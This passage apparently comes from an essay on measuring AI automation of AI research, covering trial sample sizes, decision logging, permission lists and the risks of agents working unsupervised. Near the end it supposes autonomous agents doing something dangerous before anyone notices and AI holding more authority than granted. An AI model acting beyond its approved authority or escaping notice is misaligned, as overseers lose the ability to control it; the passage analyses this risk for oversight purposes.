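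A trial like this could detect a large gap much more easily than a small one. Suppose 30 percent of the usual teams' projects succeed. If AI alone succeeds in only 10 percent, the company needs about 60 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If AI alone succeeds in 22.5 percent, a loss of 25 percent and the limit in Cotra's definition of full automation, the company needs about 540 projects in each group. A finer score than success or failure would reduce these numbers, but it would still be much easier to show that AI is far from replacing the company's researchers than to show that it has just become able to.

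Removing people from some projects also differs from removing them from all projects. An AI working alone can still use code written by people elsewhere in the company and rely on the engineers who keep the computing cluster running, so its results may be better than they would be if no one worked on any project. If any of several people would catch a disastrous mistake, a trial that removes one of them may show no loss, even though removing all of them would be ruinous. To reduce these problems, a company could give a separate group of agents its own chips and no human help for at least six months, long enough for the agents to use up the plans people had already made.

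Recording how decisions are made would be a cheaper measurement. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run. The researchers would report whether AI supplied the options or the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. A company could also have AI record its own choice before a person decides. If the person and the AI agree in 98 cases out of 100, the value of keeping people involved depends on the other two. To find out who was right, the company would have to try the AI's choice in some of the disagreements, which is practical for small experiments but not for a training run that takes months. People may also agree with the AI because they have stopped thinking for themselves, so its choice should be hidden from them until they have decided.

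Chan and colleagues also propose listing what AI may do without approval, such as changing the code of a live product or starting a training run. Such a list shows AI's formal authority, but AI may have more in practice if managers grant exceptions easily or if a person approves everything without reading it.

The most realistic trial would also be the riskiest, because a group of agents that can develop a leading model without human help might do something dangerous before anyone notices. According to Infobae, Anthropic does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of leading models without significant human oversight or understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. A cautious company could let the agents train only small models, but it would then learn less about large training runs, where mistakes cost the most and human judgment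 may be hardest to replace.
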